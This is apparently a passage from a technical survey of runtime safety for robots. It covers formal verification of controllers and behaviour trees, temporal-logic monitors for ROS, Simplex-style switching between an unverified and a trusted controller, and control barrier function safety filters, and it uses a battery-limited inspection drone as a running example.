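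D-Finder became much faster during the project. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robots in Human Environments* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2010) reported that it had found no answer for four modules in two days. An improved version later took about five minutes to show that five modules, with about $10^{90}$ possible states between them, were free of deadlocks.

### From BIP to behaviour trees

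These systems are now quite old. The journal version of the main Dala paper dates from September 2011 (Ingrand, *Publications*). LAAS has since adopted other tools for the same purpose, and Ingrand (2025) applies them to the level above the gate in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*.

A *behaviour tree* is a popular way to program what a robot should do next. A signal called a tick passes from the root through the branches. Each leaf tests a condition or performs an action, then reports success or failure. An action can also report that it is still running. Ingrand's software translates the tree into Fiacre, a formal modelling language. The TINA tools check the model by exploring its possible states, and the HIPPO engine runs the same model on the robot. This approach can find errors in the top-level programs before the robot starts, whereas R2C and the Dala controller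 guarded against such errors.

Ingrand modelled a published behaviour tree for a Mars rover that should fold its solar panels during a storm. TINA found a state in which the storm had arrived and the panels were still unfolded.

Ingrand also tested the method on a surveying drone whose battery level is good, low or critical. TINA took about an hour and a quarter to compute the model's 49 million states. It then proved that a critical battery always leads the drone to try to land, and that the drone heads for its charging station when the battery is low. If each node of the tree takes one tick, the drone starts trying to land within two ticks. When Ingrand injected random faults in the battery level and localisation, the drone behaved as expected and landed.

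These proofs are about the order of events. In the model, the battery can change from any level to any other whatever the drone is doing, and "low" and "critical" are not tied to the distance home. The proofs therefore show that a drone with a low battery will set off for the charging station, but it may not have enough energy to get there. The thresholds have to come from a separate calculation of energy use.

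### Turning a requirement into a monitor

Writing connectors by hand is laborious, and the Dala team eventually built a simpler language with rules such as "$r_1$ before $r_2$". Many other tools automatically generate the monitor from a requirement written in temporal logic.

The drone's energy requirement shows how this works. In words, the drone must never start an inspection unless its battery can cover the inspection, the return flight and the reserve. Let $s$ be true at the step when an inspection starts, let $e$ be the energy in the battery, and let $r$ be the estimated energy for the flight home in the current wind. The inspection takes 8 Wh and the reserve is 10 Wh, so the requirement is

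$$\square\,(s \rightarrow e \ge 8 + r + 10)$$

The square means "at every step" and the arrow means "if … then". The energy comparison therefore matters only when an inspection starts. The table applies the formula to the drone's flight to the mast, assuming there is no gate and the monitor can only report.

| Step | Event | Battery $e$ (Wh) | Energy needed, $8 + r + 10$ (Wh) | Condition at this step | Verdict so far |
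|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes off | 60 | 18 | Holds | No violation yet |
| 2 | Is 1 km out | 53 | 33 | Holds | No violation yet |
| 3 | Reaches the mast | 46 | 48 | Holds | No violation yet |
| 4 | Starts the inspection | 46 | 48 | Fails | Violated |
| 5 | Finishes the inspection | 38 | 48 | Holds | Violated |

At step 3, the drone has too little energy for an inspection but hasn't started one, so the condition holds. At step 4 it starts one, and the condition fails. The condition holds again at step 5 because no new inspection is starting, but the overall verdict stays "violated". Before the violation, the monitor could not give a final verdict of "satisfied", because a later step might still have broken the rule.

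A command gate would evaluate the condition before forwarding any command, so it would block the one at step 4. The gate should re-evaluate the part in brackets for each request. If it used the overall verdict instead, a single violation would make it block every later command.

The formula depends on the estimate $r$, which is only as good as the latest wind measurement. An engineer can require a recent one by adding a condition about the past. Let $w$ be true at any step when a new wind measurement arrives:

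$$\square\,\bigl(s \rightarrow (e \ge 8 + r + 10) \land \text{once}_{[0,2]}\,w\bigr)$$

The new part requires a measurement at the current step or one of the two steps before it. The monitor can check this with just a counter of the steps since the last measurement. If the last measurement was at step 1, the counter is at 3 by step 4, and the gate blocks the inspection even if the battery is full. A gate can check conditions about the past immediately because they depend only on things that have already happened.

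Engineers have to choose carefully which commands a freshness rule applies to. If the drone also needed a recent wind measurement before it could fly home, a broken wind sensor would leave it hovering at the mast until the battery ran out. The map rule jammed Dala in a similar way.

### Generating monitors from ordinary language

Requirements usually start out in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, while temporal logic is hard for most people to read. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of three tools, FRET, Ogma and Copilot, that takes requirements from ordinary language to temporal logic and produces monitors for ROS2. ROS2 is the newer version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. In ROS, separate programs called nodes exchange messages, mostly over named channels called topics.

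Engineers first enter the requirement in FRET, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, using a restricted form of English with fields for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, what must happen and how soon. In the worked example, a four-rotor aircraft is flying in strong wind. If a motor's current stays above a threshold for 10 seconds while the wind speed is also above a threshold, the current must fall to its threshold or below within the next 10 seconds.

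Even a requirement this short is easy to misread, because in FRET a condition that persists for 10 time steps must hold at the current step and the 10 before it, or 11 steps in all. FRET provides explanations, diagrams and a simulator so that engineers can check whether the formal version means what they intended. It then translates the requirement into past-time temporal logic.

Ogma turns FRET's output into a specification for Copilot, which generates the monitor as C code with a predictable running time. Ogma then creates a ROS2 node around this code. The node subscribes to the topics that carry the current and wind speed and reruns its monitors whenever a new value arrives. If a requirement fails, the node publishes an empty message on a topic reserved for that requirement.

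This chain can't block anything, so another node has to act on the violation message, for example by switching to a fallback controller. Perez and colleagues report no delay measurements, but the example requirement allows about 20 seconds of high current before it reports a violation. The report is a useful warning that the aircraft is using energy unusually fast, but engineers would need a second requirement, like the one for the drone at the mast, to find out whether the aircraft can still get home.

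Automatic generation removes much repetitive and error-prone programming, but an engineer still has to tell Ogma which topic supplies each variable, and a mistake there would give the monitor the wrong data. Perez and colleagues warn that an error in the monitoring software can affect the whole mission, for example by making the robot abandon it. This is one reason to want proofs that monitor code is correct.

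### Monitors that can block messages

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that can block messages as well as report violations. An engineer lists the topics to monitor in a configuration file, and the tool generates a monitor node and routes the messages through it. The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against the formal requirement. If a message violates the requirement, the monitor either publishes a warning and lets the message through or withholds it, depending on the settings.

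The first version of ROSMonitoring could monitor only topics. Version 2.0 adds *services*, in which one node sends another a request to do something and waits for the reply. The monitor receives the request first and passes it on only if the oracle approves. It then checks the reply the same way before returning it. This makes ROSMonitoring a command gate like the one LAAS built, and an engineer could use it to refuse the drone's request for an inspection.

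Commands on channels missing from the engineer's list bypass this gate. An older tool, ROSRV, intercepts all the messages in the system.

Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested ROSMonitoring 2.0 on the battery software of a firefighting drone. One node publishes the percentage of charge left. A second classifies it as healthy above 40%, a warning between 30% and 40%, and critical below 30%. When the status changes, the second node calls a service that changes the colour of a panel of lights. The monitor checked, among other things, that each status matched the battery reading and that each request to change the lights followed a change of status. These rules only check that the nodes are consistent with one another, so they would not reveal if 30% was too little charge for the drone to get home.

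The main difficulty was message order. Messages on a single topic normally arrive in the order in which a node sent them, but messages on different topics may not. In every run, a status often reached the monitor before the battery reading it was based on, so the oracle wrongly reported a violation. If a monitor is used to block messages, each of these false alarms could stop a legitimate command.

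Version 2.0 can put the messages back in order. It keeps a queue for each topic or service and waits until every queue contains at least one message. It then releases the oldest message and repeats. The oracle made no mistakes in the tests with this feature on.

Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues measured the delay from monitoring over ten runs. Without reordering, monitoring added a negligible amount of time to a service call. With reordering, the delay was substantial, because one channel with no new messages can hold up all the others. After the first request to set the lights, the next came only when the battery had fallen to 40%, at the sixtieth reading, so the earlier readings waited in their queue until then. The battery node published 25 readings a second, which means the oldest waited more than two seconds. That delay is acceptable for deciding whether to start an inspection, but far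 too long for stopping in front of an obstacle. They recommend reordering for safety-critical systems in which speed is not the main concern.

Reordering can also cause deadlocks. In the simplest design for the battery software, the node that classifies the charge would call the light service and wait for the reply before accepting another battery reading. The monitor would hold the service request until the next battery reading arrived, so neither could proceed. The researchers avoided this by having the node send itself a message about the change of status and call the service separately, which left it free to accept new readings. They also left that message out of the reordering because including it would have caused another deadlock.

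They plan to prove that the revised design is free of deadlocks and to add time limits to the queues. A time limit would keep a quiet channel from blocking the others forever, but if a message was only late, the monitor would again process messages in the wrong order. The 2024 version can monitor services in ROS2, but it reorders messages only in the original ROS.

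## Overriding an untrusted controller in time

A command gate suits requests such as "start the inspection", because a robot can refuse one and carry on as before. But a drone needs a constant stream of motor commands to stay in the air, so it has to replace a bad command rather than just refuse it. In *run-time assurance*, a trusted component overrides an untrusted controller when safety is at risk. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which switches between two complete controllers.

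### Why nobody has to verify the complex controller

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software in factories and weapons systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The line manager wouldn't install it because the last change to the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

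Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, its faulty output wins the vote.

Simplex instead keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from the new one. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. They invited audiences to rewrite the running control software and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but couldn't make it worse.

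In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a human could take the fast program's place.

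Motor commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because it is often impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, Simplex allows the command, even though it may be a poor one. The engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switching, and make sure that faults in the complex controller can't damage either. They don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which might be a neural network or another company's large library. More than thirty years after the pendulum, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time protection for machines with learned controllers.

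Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance over a wide range of conditions. Its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. This restriction is the main drawback of Simplex, because the normal controller can't use any capability that would take the aircraft beyond what the secondary one can recover from.

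### Which states are recoverable

A car one metre from a wall and heading straight for it at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, Phan, Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish correct states, which meet the safety requirement now, from *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the robot in correct states. A switching rule is sound if, whenever it leaves the complex controller in charge, the robot is certain to stay in recoverable states until the next check. This must be true for every command the complex controller might send, because nobody has verified which ones it will send.

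Phan and colleagues apply this to a small robot whose simple controller just stops it. To keep the geometry simple, they assume that it can turn and stop instantly. If its top speed is $v_{\max}$ and the time between checks is $D$, then before the next check it could get to any point within a distance of

$$R = v_{\max} D$$

At 0.5 m/s with ten checks a second, the robot can travel $R$ = 5 cm between checks. It may keep moving freely only if there is no obstacle within that distance. The disc of radius $R$ around the robot is a simple example of a *reachable set*, the set of all states the robot could reach within a given time under stated assumptions.

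The robot also has blind spots between its sensors, where an obstacle could be hidden. Phan and colleagues assume that obstacles have no very sharp corners or very short edges, so any obstacle close enough to matter extends into a sensor's view. This is reasonable for warehouse shelving and pallets, but a thin pole could violate the assumption, and the robot might then hit it even though every check had passed.

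### How SOTER decides when to switch

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming language built around the Simplex idea and tested on a surveillance drone. The programmer supplies an *advanced controller*, which performs well but is unverified, and a *safe controller*, which is slower but trusted. The compiler then generates a *decision module*, which switches between them.

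The programmer also defines two sets of states. "Safe" contains the states that the robot must never leave. "Safer" is a smaller set inside it, from which the robot can't get into trouble quickly. Every $D$ seconds, the decision module reads the robot's state $s$ and applies two rules:

- If the advanced controller is in charge and some sequence of commands could take the robot out of "safe" within $2D$, the safe controller takes over.
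- If the safe controller is in charge and the robot is in "safer", the advanced controller takes over again.

In symbols, the condition for an override is

$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2D) \not\subseteq \text{safe}$$

where $\text{Reach}(s, *, 2D)$ is the set of states the robot could reach from $s$ within $2D$, and the star means "under any commands at all".

The module looks ahead by $2D$ because the robot has to stay safe through two delays that can follow one another. After a check passes, the next one comes $D$ later. If that check leads to an override, the safe controller may take up to another $D$ to run, because it too runs only at intervals. Phan and colleagues look ahead by only one period because they assume the simple controller takes over immediately.

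The rule for handing control back addresses a problem that older designs often left unsolved. Wong, Schierman and colleagues found in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* that the monitored values in jet engine simulations often crossed their limits only briefly. Keeping the backup controller in charge for the rest of the flight would be safe, but perhaps needlessly cautious. Another option is a fixed waiting time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot had to stay under its safe controller for more than 12 seconds after each override. SOTER instead returns control to the advanced controller as soon as a check finds the robot in "safer".

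Calculating a reachable set can take far too long during flight, but engineers can do most of it in advance. For obstacle avoidance, Desai and colleagues used existing software to mark every place on the map from which the drone could hit something within $2D$. The decision module then only has to check whether the drone is in a marked place. SOTER lets the programmer choose $D$. A larger value moves the boundary further from the obstacles, so the slow controller is in charge more often, while a very small value can make control pass back and forth more often.

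### What the theorem requires

SOTER's theorem is that a robot that starts safe stays safe, provided that its software meets certain conditions. Desai and colleagues call a module that meets them "well-formed":

1. **Timing.** The decision module runs every $D$, and both controllers run at least that often.
2. **Outputs.** Both controllers send the same kinds of command, so that either can replace the other.
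3. **Safety.** From any state in "safe", the safe controller keeps the robot in "safe" forever.
4. **Recovery.** From any state in "safe", the safe controller eventually brings the robot into "safer" and keeps it there for at least $D$.
5. **Margin.** From any state in "safer", the robot stays in "safe" for at least $2D$, whatever commands it receives.

The safety condition requires every state in the safe set to be recoverable. This excludes a state like the car's, one metre from the wall at full speed, because the safe controller couldn't keep the car safe from there.

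The advanced controller can behave badly without violating any of the conditions, as long as it runs on time and its commands stay within the range that the engineers assumed when they calculated the reachable sets. If they assumed a top speed of 10 m/s and the controller can command 15 m/s, the theorem no longer applies.

The proof shows that one of two things is true at every moment. Either the safe controller is in charge and the robot is in "safe", or the advanced controller is in charge and no commands could take the robot out of "safe" within the next $D$. The robot is safe in both situations. To show that this remains true, Desai and colleagues go through the four things that can happen when the decision module runs:

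- **The safe controller stays in charge.** By the safety condition, it keeps the robot in "safe".
- **The safe controller hands over to the advanced one.** This happens only in "safer", so by the margin condition the robot can't leave "safe" for $2D$. At any moment before the next check, at least $D$ of that time is left, which is what the proof needs.
- **The advanced controller stays in charge.** The module has just established that no commands could take the robot out of "safe" within $2D$. Again, at least $D$ is left at any moment before the next check.
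- **The advanced controller loses control.** The robot could now leave "safe" within $2D$. But just before the check, it couldn't have left within $D$, so that much time is still available. By the timing condition, the safe controller runs at least once in that time, and from then on it keeps the robot in "safe".

This argument does not use the recovery condition, which ensures that the advanced controller eventually regains control. Without that condition, a robot could remain safely under its slow controller forever.

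The drone's software contains three of these modules: one for planning a route, one for following it and one for the battery. A second theorem shows that their guarantees all hold at once if each module is well-formed and no two modules control the same outputs. Engineers can therefore verify three small safe controllers instead of one large one.

### The battery module

In the battery module, the advanced controller simply passes the current flight plan on to the software that flies the drone. The safe controller is a planner that lands the drone from wherever it is. Let $b$ be the charge in the battery, $c$ the most energy that any commands could use in $2D$, and $L$ the energy needed to land. The safe controller takes over when

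$$b - c < L$$

Desai and colleagues set $L$ to the energy needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. This is more than the drone needs at lower heights, but engineers can calculate it once, before the flight.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the drone draws at most 720 watts and $D$ is 5 seconds. In $2D$, or 10 seconds, it can use at most 7,200 joules, or 2 Wh. If landing takes 4 Wh, the safe controller takes over when the charge is below 6 Wh. The table shows the worst case and compares it with a module that checks only 5 seconds ahead and so switches below 5 Wh.

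| Charge in Wh | Looks 10 s ahead | Looks 5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| At a check that the drone only just passes | 6 | 5 |
| At the next check, when the module switches | 5 | 4 |
| When the safe controller first runs | 4 | 3 |
| Needed to land | 4 | 4 |

With the shorter look-ahead, the module switches while the drone still has exactly enough energy to land, but the drone uses some of that energy before the safe controller starts.

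The paper defines "safe" for the battery as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this definition fails the safety condition, because a drone 100 metres up with almost no charge would count as safe but couldn't land. The switching rule avoids the problem by reserving the energy needed for landing. The proof works only if "safe" means having enough charge to land from the drone's present height.

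Control returns to the advanced controller only when the charge is above 85%, which is 51 Wh on a 60 Wh battery. The 85% figure is a design choice, since 6 Wh would satisfy the theorem's margin condition in this example. But if control returned at 6 Wh, the drone could take off and have to land again almost at once. A high threshold makes it wait for a nearly full battery. Unlike the drone's position, the charge can't recover in the air, so once the safe controller has landed the drone, somebody has to recharge it before control can return.

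This module guarantees a landing, but not necessarily at home. The drone at the mast has 46 Wh, so the module would allow the inspection. The drone would then land with 8 Wh, breaking the reserve rule without triggering an override. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simulated cars, where safety checks on the vehicle alone weren't enough to keep the mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

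To protect the reserve, the engineer needs a safe controller that flies home and a larger value for $L$. At the mast, $L$ is the 40 Wh needed to get home with the reserve intact, so the safe controller takes over below 42 Wh. If the inspection uses power at a constant rate, half of it is done by then. The command gate would have refused the whole inspection.

Even 42 Wh is too low if the advanced controller might do anything, because it could spend the 10 seconds flying away from home. At 15 m/s, it would cover 150 metres and add 2.25 Wh to the return flight. The threshold then rises to 44.25 Wh, and the override comes less than a quarter of the way through the inspection. A controller that is inspecting a mast is very unlikely to fly away like this, so many such overrides would be false alarms. Desai and colleagues point out that engineers could calculate the reachable set from what the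 advanced controller actually does. The module would then be less cautious, but the engineers would have to analyse the software that Simplex lets them leave unverified.

### The simulated flights and the 34 crashes

Desai and colleagues first showed that the drone needed protection. They had the PX4 autopilot's standard controller fly it repeatedly between four points. The drone flew fast, overshot on some turns and followed paths that hit obstacles. The table gives the average time from the first point to the last.

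| Controller | Time | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller alone | 10 s | Can collide |
| Both controllers with switching | 14 s | Protected |
| Safe controller alone | 24 s | Trusted |

Switching cost 4 seconds compared with the unsafe controller, but saved 10 compared with using the safe controller all the time.

They then ran the complete software in a simulator for 104 hours, during which the drone flew about 1,500 km between random points. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and each of these cases is called a *disengagement*. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. If the crashes are separate from the disengagements, as the definition implies, nearly a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash.

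In all 34 cases, the decision module had switched correctly, but the safe controller didn't run in time. The system hadn't met the timing condition, so the crashes don't contradict the theorem. The researchers had used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which can delay a program while it runs something else. SOTER's compiler checks that the periods the programmer specifies are suitable, but it can't make the computer keep to them. In the battery example, a safe controller that started 10 seconds after the switch instead of 5 would have 3 Wh left for a landing that needs 4.

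Desai and colleagues think a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes too, but they left that for future work. The 104 hours are therefore good evidence that the decision module switches when it should, but not that the complete system is safe. The conditions were also easy, since the drone had a map of every obstacle, none of the obstacles moved, and there was no wind.

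### Making the safe controller run on time

Sha and colleagues described this danger in 1995. They suggested either giving the safety software priority over everything else on the processor or tracking how much processor time the other programs use. Sha later listed timeliness as one of three things engineers must verify. The others are that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller works correctly despite the expected faults.

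De Niz, Andersson and Moreno at Carnegie Mellon University use two kinds of small programs, called *enforcers*, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. A *logical enforcer* checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, such as "hover". A *temporal enforcer* acts when no command has arrived. Each control program gets a budget of processor time, with a small part held in reserve. If the program hasn't finished when only the reserve is left, the temporal enforcer uses it to send a simple safe command just before the deadline.

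The researchers tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for unpredictable software. The logical enforcer checked the person's commands with a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers couldn't guarantee how long the solver would take. When this safety check ran late, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence.

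A command that arrives late is also a problem because the program calculated it from old sensor readings. De Niz and colleagues say engineers need a rule for whether to use such a command, and that the right rule depends on the application.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) addresses timing by splitting one computer into two parts with a *hypervisor*, a program that runs several isolated operating systems on the same hardware. The neural network runs under Linux in one part. The other part, which can use a real-time operating system, contains the safe controller, the safety monitor and the connections to the sensors and motors. If the neural network's output is late, the monitor can switch to the safe controller, and a fault or cyberattack on the Linux side can't stop the switch. In tests on a pendulum and a four-wheeled rover,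 this backup prevented faults that the neural networks would have caused.

### When two overrides conflict

SOTER's theorem about combining modules requires them to control different outputs. *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) shows how enforcers that control the same output can conflict. Two small drones each had one enforcer to keep it inside a fence and another to keep it away from the other drone. When one drone approached, the other's separation enforcer moved it away until it reached the fence, where no move satisfied both rules.

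The researchers had ranked the rules by priority, but the ranking only determined which rule the drone broke. It stopped at the fence when the fence rule had priority, which let the other drone come too close, and it crossed the fence when separation had priority. Each enforcer worked when it was the only one, so testing them separately wouldn't have revealed the conflict.

SOTER avoids direct conflicts of this kind by not letting two modules control the same output. It doesn't yet handle modules that need to switch together, for example when one safe controller works properly only if another is also in charge. Desai and colleagues describe this as future work.

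### Tests on real aircraft and robots

Flight tests have now covered both warnings and overrides. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, but didn't override anything. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a modified F-16 fighter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Its software blends the pilot's commands with a backup controller's instead of switching between them.

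Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of switching in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. Before the tests, they calculated the states from which a safe controller could bring the robot back without breaking this limit. They did this separately for different curves in the path, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

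While the robot drives, the decision module predicts where the advanced controller's proposed command will take it and looks up whether a safe controller could recover from there. Over more than 80,000 decisions, this check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands. Jäger and colleagues still want a formal analysis of the timing because they can't yet explain the large gap between the average and the worst case.

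SOTER's module accounts for every possible command, whereas this one predicts the effect of a single command. That makes it less cautious, but the prediction has to be accurate. In 4,000 simulated runs with the robot's steering reversed for three seconds, looking one step (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path. But the simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation, so the model matched the simulated robot exactly.

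On the real robot, one step wasn't nearly enough. The researchers injected faults while the robot drove in circles of three sizes, with either or both of two safe controllers. The table combines the results from all the set-ups.

| How far ahead the module looked | Overrides | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
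| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The calculation had left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the real robot took longer to recover than the model predicted. Looking further ahead triggers the override earlier, which compensates for the error but also gives the advanced controller less freedom. All three failures at 10 steps happened when the robot could use both safe controllers. One of these can recover from a wider range of states and the other is faster, and the robot broke the limit when the module went straight to the faster one.

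The researchers then let a neural network, which they had trained to copy a human driver, drive the robot round an urban track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief override per run, not counting those at the start and finish. The module looked 12 steps ahead in these runs, a setting the researchers hadn't tried on the circles. Of the settings they had tried there, only 15 steps prevented every violation, and they had found that number by experiment rather than by proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the original calculation, so that a proof could determine how far ahead the module needs to look.

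## Correcting a command as little as possible

During a Simplex override, the robot stops working on its task, which is often unnecessary. If a robot is driving diagonally towards a wall, only its movement towards the wall is dangerous, and the robot could safely keep moving along the wall. A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe command and lets safe commands through unchanged. As with Simplex, nobody has to verify the controller that sends the commands, so it can be learned.

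A filter can also act gradually, making slight corrections some way from the limit and strengthening them as the robot gets closer. Simplex instead replaces the controller completely at a boundary.

### How a barrier function limits the robot

Engineers often build safety filters from a *control barrier function*, a formula $h$ that turns the robot's state $x$ into a single number, its safety margin. The robot is safe when $h(x) \ge 0$, and the states that meet this condition form the safe set. For a slow robot near a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall.

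Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when $h$ never falls at the edge, where $h = 0$. A rule that applies only at the edge gives no warning before the robot gets there. Some later methods required that $h$ never fall anywhere, but then the robot could never move closer to the wall at all. The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but no faster than a chosen multiple $\gamma$ of its present value:

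$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

$\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s, and a robot 0.4 m away at up to 0.4 m/s. Ames and colleagues also allow a nonlinear function of $h$ in place of a constant multiple. The constant is common, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it for all its filters.

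To see why the condition keeps the robot safe, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and look at how the product changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}h\right) = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h + \gamma h\right) \ge 0$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. The margin can shrink towards zero, but if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the safe set, $h$ becomes negative and the same condition makes it rise again.

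On every control cycle, the filter takes the requested command $u_{\text{req}}$ and looks for the nearest command that meets the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

If the robot is 0.4 m from the wall and its controller commands 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

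In many robot models, the command affects $\dot h$ linearly. The search is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly. With one safety condition and no limits on the command, a formula gives the answer. With more conditions, the robot normally needs a solver, which can be too slow for machines that need new commands very frequently. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by deriving formulas for different regions, so that the robot switches formulas only when the region changes.

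### An energy filter for the drone

For the drone at the mast, the margin is the energy left over after the flight home and the reserve. Let $E$ be the energy in the battery in Wh, $d$ the distance from home in kilometres, $c$ the assumed cost of the return flight in Wh per kilometre, and $R$ the reserve:

$$h = E - c\,d - R$$

With $c = 15$ and $R = 10$, the drone arrives at the mast with $h = 46 - 30 - 10 = 6$ Wh.

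Two things reduce $h$: using energy and flying further away. If the drone draws $P$ watts and moves away from home at $v$ km/h, then $\dot h = -P - cv$, and the filter's condition becomes

$$P + c\,v \le \gamma h$$

Every term is in watts, because a watt is one watt-hour per hour. When $h = 0$, the right-hand side is zero. The drone always draws some power, so $v$ has to be negative, which means the drone must head home at a speed of at least $P/c$.

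Suppose the drone draws 240 W hovering in the wind and 540 W flying home at its top speed of 36 km/h, with power rising evenly in between. The 8 Wh inspection then takes two minutes. Let $\gamma$ be 60 per hour, so that $h$ may never fall at a rate that would use it up in less than one minute. The filter starts working when the drone reaches the mast.

| Margin $h$ (Wh) | Fastest allowed fall in $h$ (W) | Minimum speed towards home (km/h) |
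|---|---|---|
| 6 | 360 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 9 |
| 2 | 120 | 18 |
| 1 | 60 | 27 |
| 0 | 0 | 36 |

The drone hovers freely for 30 seconds, by which time $h$ is down to 4 Wh. From then on, the filter pushes it towards home, gently at first. Even if the planner keeps commanding it to hover, the drone flies back and lands with just over 10 Wh.

This doesn't help much with the inspection, because a drone can't inspect a mast while drifting away from it. The command gate would have refused the inspection, which wastes less energy. A filter is more useful for a task the robot can partly complete, such as surveying a field, where the drone could keep taking photographs on the way back.

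The choice of $\gamma$ also affects when the filter intervenes and how quickly its corrections grow. At 240 per hour, the drone could hover until $h$ fell to 1 Wh, but the filter would then have to strengthen its corrections four times as quickly as at 60 per hour. At 60 per hour, a filter running from takeoff would also have slowed the drone over roughly the last 300 metres before the mast. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) treats this adjustability as an advantage over filters that typically act only at the edge of the safe set.

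No value of $\gamma$ helps if the energy assumed for the return flight is too low. At $h = 0$ and its top speed of 36 km/h, the drone meets the condition only if it draws at most $15 \times 36 = 540$ W. If a stronger wind raises the draw to 600 W, the drone would need to fly at 40 km/h, so no command satisfies the condition. Even at top speed, $h$ then falls by 60 Wh per hour. Over the 200-second flight from the mast, the drone uses 3.3 Wh of its reserve and lands with 6.7 Wh.

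A drone that draws 600 W at 36 km/h uses 16.7 Wh per kilometre, not the assumed 15. The filter's guarantee therefore holds only while the drone uses no more energy per kilometre than assumed. The condition tends to push a negative $h$ back up, which works for a robot that is too close to a wall and can back away. It doesn't help here, because the drone can't put energy back into its battery, and when $h$ is negative the condition requires an even higher speed.

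The engineer could assume 18 Wh per kilometre instead, which would cover a draw of up to 648 W. But the drone would then reach the mast with $h = 0$ and have to turn back immediately.

### Robots that have to reach a charger

Researchers have built similar filters for robots that recharge themselves. With these filters, a robot can keep adjusting how much of its task it does as its battery runs down. Other designs switch between modes instead. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) uses separate modes for covering an area, returning to base and recharging.

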